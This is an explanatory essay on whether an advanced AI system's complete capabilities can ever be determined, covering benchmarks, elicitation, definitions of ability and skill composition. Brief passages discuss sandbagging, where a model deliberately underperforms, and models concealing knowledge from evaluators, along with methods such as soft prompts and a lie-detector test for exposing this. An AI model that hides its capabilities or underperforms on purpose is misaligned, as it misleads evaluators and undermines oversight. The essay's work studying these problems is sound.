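# Can the Full Set of an Advanced AI System's Capabilities Ever Be Determined?

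## The question, and how capabilities are found today

A capability of an AI system is something it can do reliably under some conditions, whether or not it has ever done it. Examples include answering questions in Farsi and finding a security flaw in software. Not even the companies that make today's most advanced systems can list everything those systems can do. Developers discover some capabilities by running tests, and users discover more after release.

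*AI governance challenges part 1* is an undated article on unexpected capabilities by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. According to the article, it is unknown whether anyone will ever be able to determine the complete set of an advanced system's capabilities, even if scientists come to understand its inner workings better. This is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible. CFG's reasons mostly concern how researchers test systems now. It gives no separate argument that better understanding might not be enough, and that claim is much harder to judge.

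### Training, weights and interpretability

Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule. A tax program computes a deduction because someone typed in the formula, and a reader can find that line in the code. Advanced AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules. A neural network is in effect one enormous formula. It takes in text or images as numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and puts out more numbers, which software turns back into words or pictures. The adjustable numbers inside the formula, called weights, determine how input becomes output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions.

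Training sets the weights. A language model is a network that continues text. To train one, software feeds it a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software measures how far this prediction was from the word that actually followed. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights a little. The process repeats for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Later training rewards answers that people prefer, or answers that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and coding.

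No one specifies a skill at any point in this process. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. CFG describes such systems as "grown, not built". For example, the AI company Anthropic recently limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking, though it had not trained the model on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

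A developer who holds the weights can calculate the network's response to any single input exactly, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 pieces each, and nobody will ever run more than a tiny fraction of them. To say anything about the rest, a researcher needs to find patterns in the calculation that hold across many inputs, and these are not visible in a table of weights. Sharkey and colleagues recount that early attempts to read networks one neuron (one small unit of the calculation) at a time ran into difficulty because some neurons respond to several kinds of thing.

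Interpretability is the study of this internal computation to explain behaviour. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer a network break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve some other practical goal. Testing cannot provide predictions on arbitrary inputs, so any hope of answering CFG's doubt has to rest on interpretability. Its methods cannot yet provide them either. Bengio and colleagues judge the methods unreliable because they depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

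### Testing and use

People learn what a model can do by observing its behavior. An evaluator who has a capability in mind collects tasks that seem to require it, runs the model on them, and scores the results. A fixed collection of such tasks is called a benchmark.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons for both. Benchmark tasks resemble the tasks that current training methods handle well, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low because a model may be stopped by a CAPTCHA, a policy refusal or a broken server, all unrelated to the skill being tested. An evaluator can clear such obstacles by hand for a few tasks but hardly for hundreds.

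A low score may also mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance, can change the result greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a benchmark of security flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, meaning software around the model that supplies tools and structure. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several.

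After release, the public takes over the search. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, and they typed in things that OpenAI had never thought of. CFG's example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT defined the word "distribute" instead. This is more a malfunction than a capability, so it supports CFG's case only loosely, but it does show that a developer's own tests can miss such behaviour. CFG also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. By 2023, researchers had a name for these undiscovered capabilities, "capability overhang", which *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed among the limits of testing.

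### One hundred tests for lying

CFG uses a thought experiment to illustrate the central weakness of testing. Suppose someone wants to prove that a model is incapable of lying, and runs one hundred tests that try to get it to lie. A single lie would be strong evidence that the model can lie, but if it never lies, that proves only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

A clean record is evidence, and its strength can be calculated. If the hundred tests are independent samples of the situations that matter, a model that lies in 5% of such situations would pass all hundred less than 1% of the time, so a clean record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that lies in 1% of them would pass 37% of the time, and one that lies in 0.1% would pass 90% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean tests are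 needed before the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% failure rate drops below 5%. Kaur was partly arguing against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean record can be stronger evidence about common behaviour than a single observed failure, but it is very weak evidence about rare behaviour.

These calculations estimate how *often* a model lies, but CFG's example began with whether it *can*. How often it lies depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Almost any language model will write a con man's patter for a novel on request, so it can produce falsehoods meant to deceive, but whether it deceives a customer who asks an honest question is a matter of propensity. One hundred tests without a lie put a limit on that propensity and provide almost no evidence about whether the model can lie. Kaur makes the same distinction, arguing that if the question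 is whether a model could produce some output under *any* method of elicitation, failing to find that output barely changes the odds, however many tests are run.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found a gap of this kind. It tested whether three models, in stories and problem-solving tasks, offered solutions that work outside ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones. The models did not offer such solutions on their own, but when asked for them outright in 90 separate trials, they complied 80 to 87% of the time. These trials were an informal check and were not meant to measure frequencies, but they are enough to show that a model's not producing some kind of content is poor evidence that it can't.

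Positive results also need some care, because a lie and a mistake can look identical from the outside. A false answer is a lie only if the model had the true answer available.

### Listing, deciding and setting a ceiling

"Determining the capabilities" of a system can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

The listing question is whether every capability of a given system can be listed. CFG compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who have not been told how many eggs there are, and so cannot know when they have found them all. An answer would need both an inventory and some guarantee that nothing is missing from it.

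The yes-or-no question is whether we can determine if a system has a capability that someone has already named. For example, can this model give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon? In 2025 several companies tested their new models for this capability and got no clear answer. Their tests "could not rule out the possibility", Bengio and colleagues report, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

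The ceiling question is whether a named capability can be shown to lie below a stated level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works on a version of it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. The staff measure how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to a model's successes and failures on them. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The method needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that the estimate of its time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

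Anthropic had the same trouble with its own tests. Its safety policy has a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), written by a METR staff member in a personal capacity, reports that Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations that had ruled out this capability in earlier models. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model did not yet meet the threshold.

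In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable systems for a while, but METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

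Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Even a perfect method for answering yes-or-no questions would not produce a list of capabilities, because someone must first think of each capability to ask about. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that no human has considered, so no evaluator would have asked about them. A "yes" also does not set a ceiling. We can know that a model can find security flaws without knowing whether it can find flaws that the best human experts have missed. A "no" is harder to establish because it sets the ceiling at the lowest possible level. A ceiling can sometimes be found without knowing much else about the system. For example, a program that can output only a hundred words cannot write a novel in one run.

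### The same questions among researchers

Researchers in the field share CFG's doubt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 200 open research questions, and several are versions of the ones above. One is how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input. Another is whether some method could discover capabilities automatically, by breaking a model's behaviour down into a small set of components that combine to produce the rest. Such a method would be a start on the listing question. Others are how to tell a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but does not use it, and how to elicit capabilities reliably.

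Two years later, there are partial answers. On elicitation, Nordby (2025) proposes in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* to let an optimiser write the prompt. A soft prompt is a string of numbers in place of words, which the optimiser tunes with the same mathematics used to train the model. Nordby argues that because this mathematics works directly on the model's internals, the model cannot hide from it as it might from a human questioner. But an optimiser needs a target. Barnett and Thiergart make this objection to fine-tuning, or further training, as a means of elicitation, because nobody has training examples of a skill that humans lack.

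*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) looks for unused skill by adapting the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner compares a suspect's bodily reactions to the true detail of a crime and to plausible alternatives. The researchers make a similar comparison of a model's internal activity to see whether a wrong answer means the model is concealing knowledge or lacks it. The method works on models that have not been trained to evade it. Interpretability here provides information that outputs cannot, though the examiner still has to know what to ask about.

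Automatic discovery looks further off. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

The problem of proving that a capability is absent has drawn the most theoretical work. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on a test set that may have been in the model's training data. Accurate evaluation is then possible only if nearly all the inputs that matter come from a small set. In some natural cases, evaluation improves if the evaluator can ask the model even a few more questions. The paper addresses accurate scoring over a given range of inputs, which is a more modest goal than showing that a capability is absent on every input.

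*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) more directly addresses whether a capability can be shown to be absent, and its result is mostly negative. To do a task, a model must be able to tell certain inputs apart. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and some finer ones, can answer as though the finer ones did not exist, and its replies will not reveal them. A model that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions gives the same reply to both inputs, so it fails once the evaluator has tried both. Behavioural tests can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction, but cannot establish that it fails to draw one unless the model cooperates. The proof covers what a model could conceal in principle, not whether a particular model could work out the necessary replies. Examining a model's internal states does not fully remove the limit, because a tool that cannot tell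 those states apart cannot prove that the model lacks the corresponding distinction.

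## What it means for a system to have a capability

A capability can be defined as something a system can do reliably under some conditions. This definition is good enough for most purposes, but it leaves some cases open. A model may give the right answer only because the answer was in its prompt. Or it may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, which makes it unclear whether it had the skill all along. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases in people, mostly because of their interest in free will. Harding and Sharadin used that debate to define capability for AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

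### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed. To have the ability, he must get it right across a range of vases, so the first requirement is reliability. They also imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every word-piece at random. It could produce any text that a real language model produces, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, its chance of producing a given ten-piece answer is about 1 in 10^47, and hardly anyone would say that it can answer questions.

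Kevin may also have the ability and still fail, because the light is poor or he is distracted. Cognitive scientists call the underlying capacity competence, and what a person or system actually does on a given occasion performance. The second requirement is that a definition keep the two apart. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe several ways in which a language model with the competence can fail:

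- The test may demand something extra. When researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, the results were often worse than when they simply checked which sentence the models rated as more probable.
- The model may have too little computing time. One experimental model can rerun part of its processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few reruns it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".
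- Another process inside the network may interfere. In small networks that learned a form of addition, researchers found a general method already in place while memorised answers still spoiled the results on new problems.

The third requirement is that a model's success not be a coincidence. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has memorised them, or because he sorts by wear and the forgeries happen to be more worn. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Real evaluations have the same problem. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse once researchers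 wrote examples on which the shortcuts fail.

### The definition and a test for trying

A simple definition meets the first two requirements: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Background conditions are everything besides the weights that affects performance, such as the prompt, the sampling method, the tools and the computing time. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most practitioners have something like this in mind. But the evaluator could choose a prompt that contains the answer, so any model that can copy a number would count as able to do any sum.

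Their own definition adds a condition to exclude such cases. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for this aiming and don't claim that models have a will or intentions.

Whether a model is trying to add can be tested by changing the question. Some changes should alter the answer, such as replacing 23 with 24. Others should not, such as writing "plus" for "+" or asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". These are the answers to expect:

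| What the model receives | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| An instruction to output 57, then the question | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| An instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60, then the question | 57, by luck | any number from 50 to 60 | any number from 50 to 60 |

Only a model that is adding should show the pattern in the top row. An evaluator can also test the rival explanation directly by changing the 57 in the instruction to another number and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

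A model can try to do a task and still fail. Suppose a model adds each column of digits but never carries, so it gives 52 for 27 + 35. Its answer depends on the numbers and not on how the question is worded, so it is trying to add, but it gets the sum wrong whenever it needs to carry.

Ignoring coincidental successes, a model's score on a test is the share of questions it tries multiplied by its success rate on those questions. A score of 30% could come from a model that refuses 70% of the questions and gets the rest right, or from one that tries every question and gets 30% right. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain the effects of common techniques such as training on human preferences, which makes a model much less likely to try harmful tasks but mostly leaves its ability to do them intact. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found experimentally that systems with similar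 capabilities can differ predictably in task performance because of differences in propensities such as risk aversion.

### "Able" and "unable"

On this definition, a model is able to do something if at least one suitable set of background conditions exists. An evaluator who finds one prompt with which a model reliably adds has shown that it can add, even if many other prompts failed. A claim that a model is unable to add covers every possible prompt, tool and sampling method, because it means that no suitable set of conditions exists.

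*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single correct answer does not show that a model has a capability, since it may be luck, and that a single wrong answer does even less to show that the model lacks it. Repeated success under one set of conditions can establish that the model has the capability, but repeated failure under those conditions does not rule out success under others.

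Harding and Sharadin's procedure for evaluators has a gap here. The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any of the sets. If it doesn't, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the ability. But this conclusion covers all possible conditions, and the evaluator has tried only some of them, so they need a reason to think the model would do no better under the untried ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a reasonable standard: failure shows that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it.

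Saying that a system lacks a capability is therefore a claim about all conditions. So is setting a ceiling on its performance, which means that no conditions would bring it above a stated level. A complete list of capabilities requires establishing that the system has every capability on the list and lacks all others. It also requires a way of counting capabilities, which the definition does not provide.

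Other definitions make it easier to establish that a system lacks a capability. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline. An evaluator can estimate that average by sampling, whether the result shows that the system has the capability or lacks it. But a skill that appears with one prompt in a thousand barely moves the average, and a malicious user would look for that prompt. The paper separately calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it. Showing that a capability is absent in this sense again requires a claim about all prompts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead fixes a computing budget and sorts tasks by whether the model's chance of solving them is practically zero, reliably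 high, or in between, so a finding that the model lacks a capability holds only for that budget.

### "Would succeed if it tried"

The idea behind Harding and Sharadin's definition, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried, goes back to the philosopher David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews objections to this idea, including the case of a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses, which is similar to an example of J. L. Austin's. The golfer surely had the ability to make the putt, even though she missed. A common reply is that she has the general ability to sink such putts but lacked the ability to sink this one at that moment. Harding and Sharadin define general abilities and require reliable success over many attempts, so a single miss is not a counterexample to their definition.

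A system may also succeed by luck, which raises the question of whether it has the capability at all. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime does not have the ability to hit it. Mandelkern (2023) disagrees in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, arguing from people's judgments of probability that ability does not require control. This dispute matters less for AI models because software can repeat an attempt. If a model finds a working attack once in 1,000 tries on average, a user who makes 1,000 tries and can check the results has a 63% chance of getting at least one. With enough tries and a good way of checking, an unreliable model becomes part of a reliable system. Harding and Sharadin accept that even one success may be a concern for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech.

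The most damaging objection comes from Keith Lehrer. He imagined being offered a bowl of red candy while having a pathological aversion to it. He would succeed if he tried to take a piece, but he cannot take one because the aversion leaves him unable to choose to.

An AI model that never tries raises the same difficulty. If "whenever it tries, it succeeds" only rules out failed attempts, it is true of any model that makes no attempts. The model that outputs random word-pieces would then qualify for every ability, since its answers change with the wording and so never count as trying. Harding and Sharadin partly avoid this by treating the evidence as weak when few attempts remain after sorting. They discuss a harder case, in which training has worked so well that no prompt would make a model try to produce hate speech. The training seems to have removed the ability, but one might still judge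 that the model would succeed if it tried. They are unsure whether that judgment is even definitely true or false.

To fix this problem, Donald Davidson replaced trying with having suitable beliefs and desires, but Lehrer's man cannot have the desire either. Christopher Peacocke added that trying must be a realistic possibility. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* entry gives a counterexample in which a man's aversion is a passing mood. He could easily have been in a different mood, but while this one lasts he still cannot take the candy.

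In 2017 Mandelkern and two co-authors proposed that a person can do something if trying some action that is "practically available" to her would lead her to do it. The action she tries can differ from the one she performs. In Mandelkern's example, a dart player who unknowingly sees left and right reversed can hit the left side of the board by trying to hit the right. On this account, being unable to do something means that no available action would work. An objection in the encyclopedia is that the proposal does not explain what makes an action available to most people but not to Lehrer's man.

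Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This replaces a vague idea with a probability, but the probability depends on the prompt and the other background conditions. To know that a model would *never* try something, an evaluator would again need to know about all of those conditions.

### Hidden abilities and lookalikes

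Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is less of a problem for the definition of a capability than for the behavioural test. Suppose a model can add but always gives a number one too low. It answers 56 to 23 + 34, and 57 when 23 becomes 24, however the question is worded. The model is not aiming at the right sum, so these answers should not count against its ability. Under the behavioural test, however, it counts as trying to add and failing, and an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell the difference.

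Two different abilities can also produce the same behaviour. A model could store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers in a table. Millière and Rathkopf would say this model is not competent at addition, because it cannot solve new problems. Harding and Sharadin would accept that it can add two-digit numbers, since they also credit Kevin with the relevant ability if he has memorised every Ming vase. The views are compatible, because the table leaves no new two-digit problems to solve. An evaluator can expose the table by asking the model to add three-digit numbers.

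Some pairs of abilities are harder to tell apart. Harding and Sharadin mention "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together, which might produce the same behaviour in all conditions. If so, the difference doesn't affect what users can get the system to do. The practical danger is a pair of abilities that produce the same behaviour on every input anyone has tried but different behaviour on some other input.

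Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test is not always adequate. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes what the output should be, so there may be no irrelevant changes to test with. More generally, behaviour never fully settles which explanation of it is best. They conclude that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal representations and intervene on them, and they suggest that interpretability researchers look for internal signs of trying. A reliable sign would expose the model that answers 56, but it would be evidence only about the conditions under which someone had run the model. To support the claim that a model is unable to do something, researchers would also need to understand the mechanism well enough to predict what it would do under other conditions.

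### Where the model ends and its scaffolding begins

All of this assumes a distinction between the model and its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of word-pieces and scores every possible next piece. The background conditions include the software that cuts text into pieces, the method for choosing the next piece from the scores, the developer's hidden instructions, the filters and the tools. They say this division is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model.

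The choice affects how to describe results like those from Naptime, scaffolding that made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting security flaws without changing its weights. If the scaffolding is a background condition, GPT-4 Turbo had the capability all along. But Harding and Sharadin also say that sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model, and they don't specify how complex it has to be. If scaffolding sent every sum to a calculator and ignored the model's answer, arithmetic would not be the model's capability.

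Further training changes the weights, so on their view it produces a new model. But if a very small amount of training brings out a skill, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard a skill is to elicit by how much training it takes.

A filter can block a model's ability from outside without removing it. Philosophers call this masking. A crystal glass stuffed with packing material, for example, is still fragile, though it would not break if struck. Some philosophers define abilities as dispositions, like fragility, partly to deal with masking. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this approach keeps some of the problems of defining an ability as "would succeed if she tried". Harding and Sharadin apply masking to a filter that stops every harmful output, and conclude that the model keeps its ability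 but the model and filter together lack it.

How hard it is to show that a system is unable to do something therefore depends on what is being released. If a customer-service system offers users a fixed menu of twenty questions, an evaluator can test each one many times. If users can type anything into a chatbot, there are too many possible prompts to check, though the company still controls the filters and tools. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, add their own tools and train the model further.

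## Whether there is a complete set to determine

Harding and Sharadin's definition helps an evaluator decide whether a model has a particular capability, but not how to count capabilities. There is a definite complete set only if there is a fact about what belongs in it. That is doubtful for three reasons. People can describe the same abilities in broad or narrow terms, abilities combine to make new ones, and a user can tell a model how to do almost anything if it follows instructions well.

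### Broad and narrow capabilities

Arithmetic is a capability, and so is adding 23 and 34. A list of what a model can do might have one entry for arithmetic, four for the basic operations, or 8,100 for the sums of two-digit numbers. All three lists could be correct for the same model. Which list is complete depends on the vocabulary used to describe capabilities, which the definition doesn't specify.

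Psychologists faced a similar problem with human abilities. People who do well on one reading test tend to do well on others, so a single underlying score, called a factor, can stand in for many results. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues looked for such factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three that accounted for 82% of the variation and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Maimon and colleagues later analysed 60 models and 44 tasks and identified eight core skills.

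Twenty-nine models is a small sample for factor analysis, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three factors fitted the data rather poorly. A second analysis, with a method better suited to small samples, produced much the same factors, though none of them included the LSAT, a law school entrance exam. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the more serious criticism that a factor may measure little more than model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, and it fitted a large set of benchmark results better than ordinary factor analysis did.

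Even a flawless factor analysis would summarize a model's capabilities without listing them. Factors describe how models differ on the tasks tested, so they can't reveal a skill that all 29 models share equally or one that none of the 27 tasks requires. A model with a high reasoning score is more likely to solve a new reasoning problem, but the score doesn't show which problems it can solve. A narrow and dangerous skill could easily fall in the 18% of variation that the factors don't explain, or outside the tests altogether.

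If networks were built from natural units of skill, the vocabulary would not be a matter of choice. Under the "quanta hypothesis", from 2023, skills are discrete units, a few needed often and most needed rarely, which together produce the smooth improvement that researchers see as models grow. But the units can't be identified from that smooth improvement alone, so someone would still have to find them inside the network.

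### Whether the parts predict the combination

Suppose researchers did agree on a vocabulary of 1,000 basic skills. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five of them, and testing each combination once, at one test a second, would take about 260,000 years.

Even an infinite set can be definite and easy to describe. For example, "can add any two whole numbers" covers infinitely many sums. If a model that has mastered the parts could always combine them, a list of 1,000 skills and one sentence about combining them would describe all 8.25 trillion sets. So the important question is whether mastery of the parts predicts mastery of the combination.

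*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that it does, on average and with enough scale. The paper models language as a huge collection of short passages, each of which takes several skills to understand. It assumes that a set of skills exists, without listing them, and that each passage draws its skills from this set at random. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about passages that need that skill.

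Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. Because skills are scattered at random, these mistakes cannot fall heavily on a large share of the skills, so the model must have some minimum competence on most of them. Now suppose a larger model makes mistakes on only 5%. If we join the passages in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, and each pair is in effect a longer passage that draws on random *pairs* of skills. The same calculation then guarantees that the larger model has the same minimum competence on most pairs of skills as the smaller model has on most single skills. In practice, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the relevant error, which extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs. Another tenfold increase in both extends it to sets of four.

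The guarantee covers *most* combinations. A model that was competent at 99% of the 8.25 trillion combinations would still have about 82 billion exceptions, and the theorem does not identify them. The theorem also sets only a minimum, so a model may be able to do more than it guarantees.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested models on random combinations of language skills. It used a list of 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing. The model had to use all the chosen skills in a few sentences about a randomly chosen topic. Counting the best of three attempts, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 68% of three, 52% of four, 36% of five and 29% of six. If each skill had succeeded or failed independently, 94% at two skills would have implied about 86% at five, rather than 36%. Some of the shortfall may come from the strict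 limit on the number of sentences.

Some of the combinations GPT-4 produced were new rather than repeated from its training text. In a harder version of the test that left out the most common skills, it earned full marks on 12% of five-skill combinations. Yu and colleagues estimate that at most 7% of these combinations of skills and topic had ever appeared together in a large training corpus, so more than a third of the successes must have been new. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently in text. With Yu and colleagues' method, a few hundred random draws give a good estimate of the *share* of combinations a model can manage, but they don't provide a list of which ones.

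Knowing exactly which skills a model has makes it easier to test whether having those skills is enough to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) made a separate soft prompt (tuned numbers in place of words) for each of several simple operations on digits, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One operation moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits in pairs, turning that result into 66747328. Nearly all the skills worked well alone. When the researchers put two of them in the same prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on every model tested. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% when they ran the model twice and passed the first result to the second run.

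Success even depended on which version of a skill the model had. After the researchers retrained skills alongside particular partner skills, the median accuracy of the combinations was 98% on one model and 95% on another. When they replaced those partners with separately learned versions of the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone, median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. These were small models with artificial skills, so the numbers may be a poor guide to how a leading chatbot would perform. But they show that a system that can do A and can do B cannot always do A and then B in one go.

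Studies that train the weights themselves have found similar results. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but still mostly failed on problems that needed two together. Practice at combining skills seems to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended an existing ability to combine steps but did not create one, although a 2025 experiment it cites found the opposite. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing the skills separately may not be enough for the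 combined tasks.

Training does not make the pattern regular, though. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to build expressions with structures they had not seen in training, but stayed weak on some structures no deeper than the ones they had mastered. So a short description of a model's abilities that lists the parts and gives a rule for combining them would have exceptions that nobody can yet predict.

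### A network that can compute anything

The third problem would remain even if the first two were solved. Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. A function is computable if some program, with enough time and memory, can calculate its value for every input it covers. Each function needs its own prompt, but that prompt works for all inputs.

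The proof shows how to build the network as a general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its software. The prompt contains a program in a very simple language, with instructions such as moving one cell to the left, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The network carries out the program one step at a time, writing down each step and reading back over the record to work out where it has got to.

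The theorem depends on some generous assumptions. Qiu and colleagues designed the network by hand rather than training it. Its arithmetic is exact, whereas real networks round their numbers. It attends only to the highest-scoring positions in earlier text, whereas real models blend information from many positions. It can also write out as many steps as the computation requires. No existing chatbot meets these conditions, but one that can follow written steps without making mistakes behaves like such a computer for as long as it keeps going.

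This threatens to make the set of capabilities trivial. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only one suitable set of background conditions, and these include the prompt. Qiu and colleagues' network would therefore have every capability that any computer program could have. That complete set is easy to state, but every universal network would have the same one, and so would a laptop with unlimited memory.

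Harding and Sharadin's test for trying does not solve the problem. It catches a model that copies its answer from the prompt. A network with an addition program in its prompt would pass, because its answers change correctly with the numbers. It really is adding, but the method came from whoever wrote the prompt. (Universality also gives rise to undecidable questions, which no single algorithm can answer in every case, but that is a separate difficulty.)

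### Bringing out a capability and teaching one

An obvious fix is to count only what the weights contribute. Nobody would say that a new laptop can do a tax return before someone has installed the software. The evaluator then needs to measure how much of a success came from outside the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for help given as training examples.

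It works in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, the answer costs 3 bits, the information needed to pick out one of eight equally likely options. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and certainty costs nothing. An evaluator trains the model on *n* examples and records what each correct answer costs just before the model learns from it. The evaluator adds up these costs, then subtracts what *n* new examples would cost the finished model:

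EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × L

Here EDL is the excess description length, ℓ₁ is the code length of the first answer, ℓ₂ that of the second and so on, and L is the average code length of a new answer after training. EDL measures the information the model has learned from the examples and can use on new cases. If the answers are random, there is nothing to learn, so EDL is about zero even if the model memorises them all.

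Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show how the measure separates latent capabilities, which the weights already support, from newly taught ones. In one case, a model already knows eight methods and only has to find out which one the user wants. Suppose the eight methods give eight different answers to the first question. The correct answer then costs 3 bits, and it rules out seven of the methods. Every later answer costs nothing, so EDL is 3 bits however long the training continues. (If the question had only two possible answers, the first example could supply at most 1 bit.)

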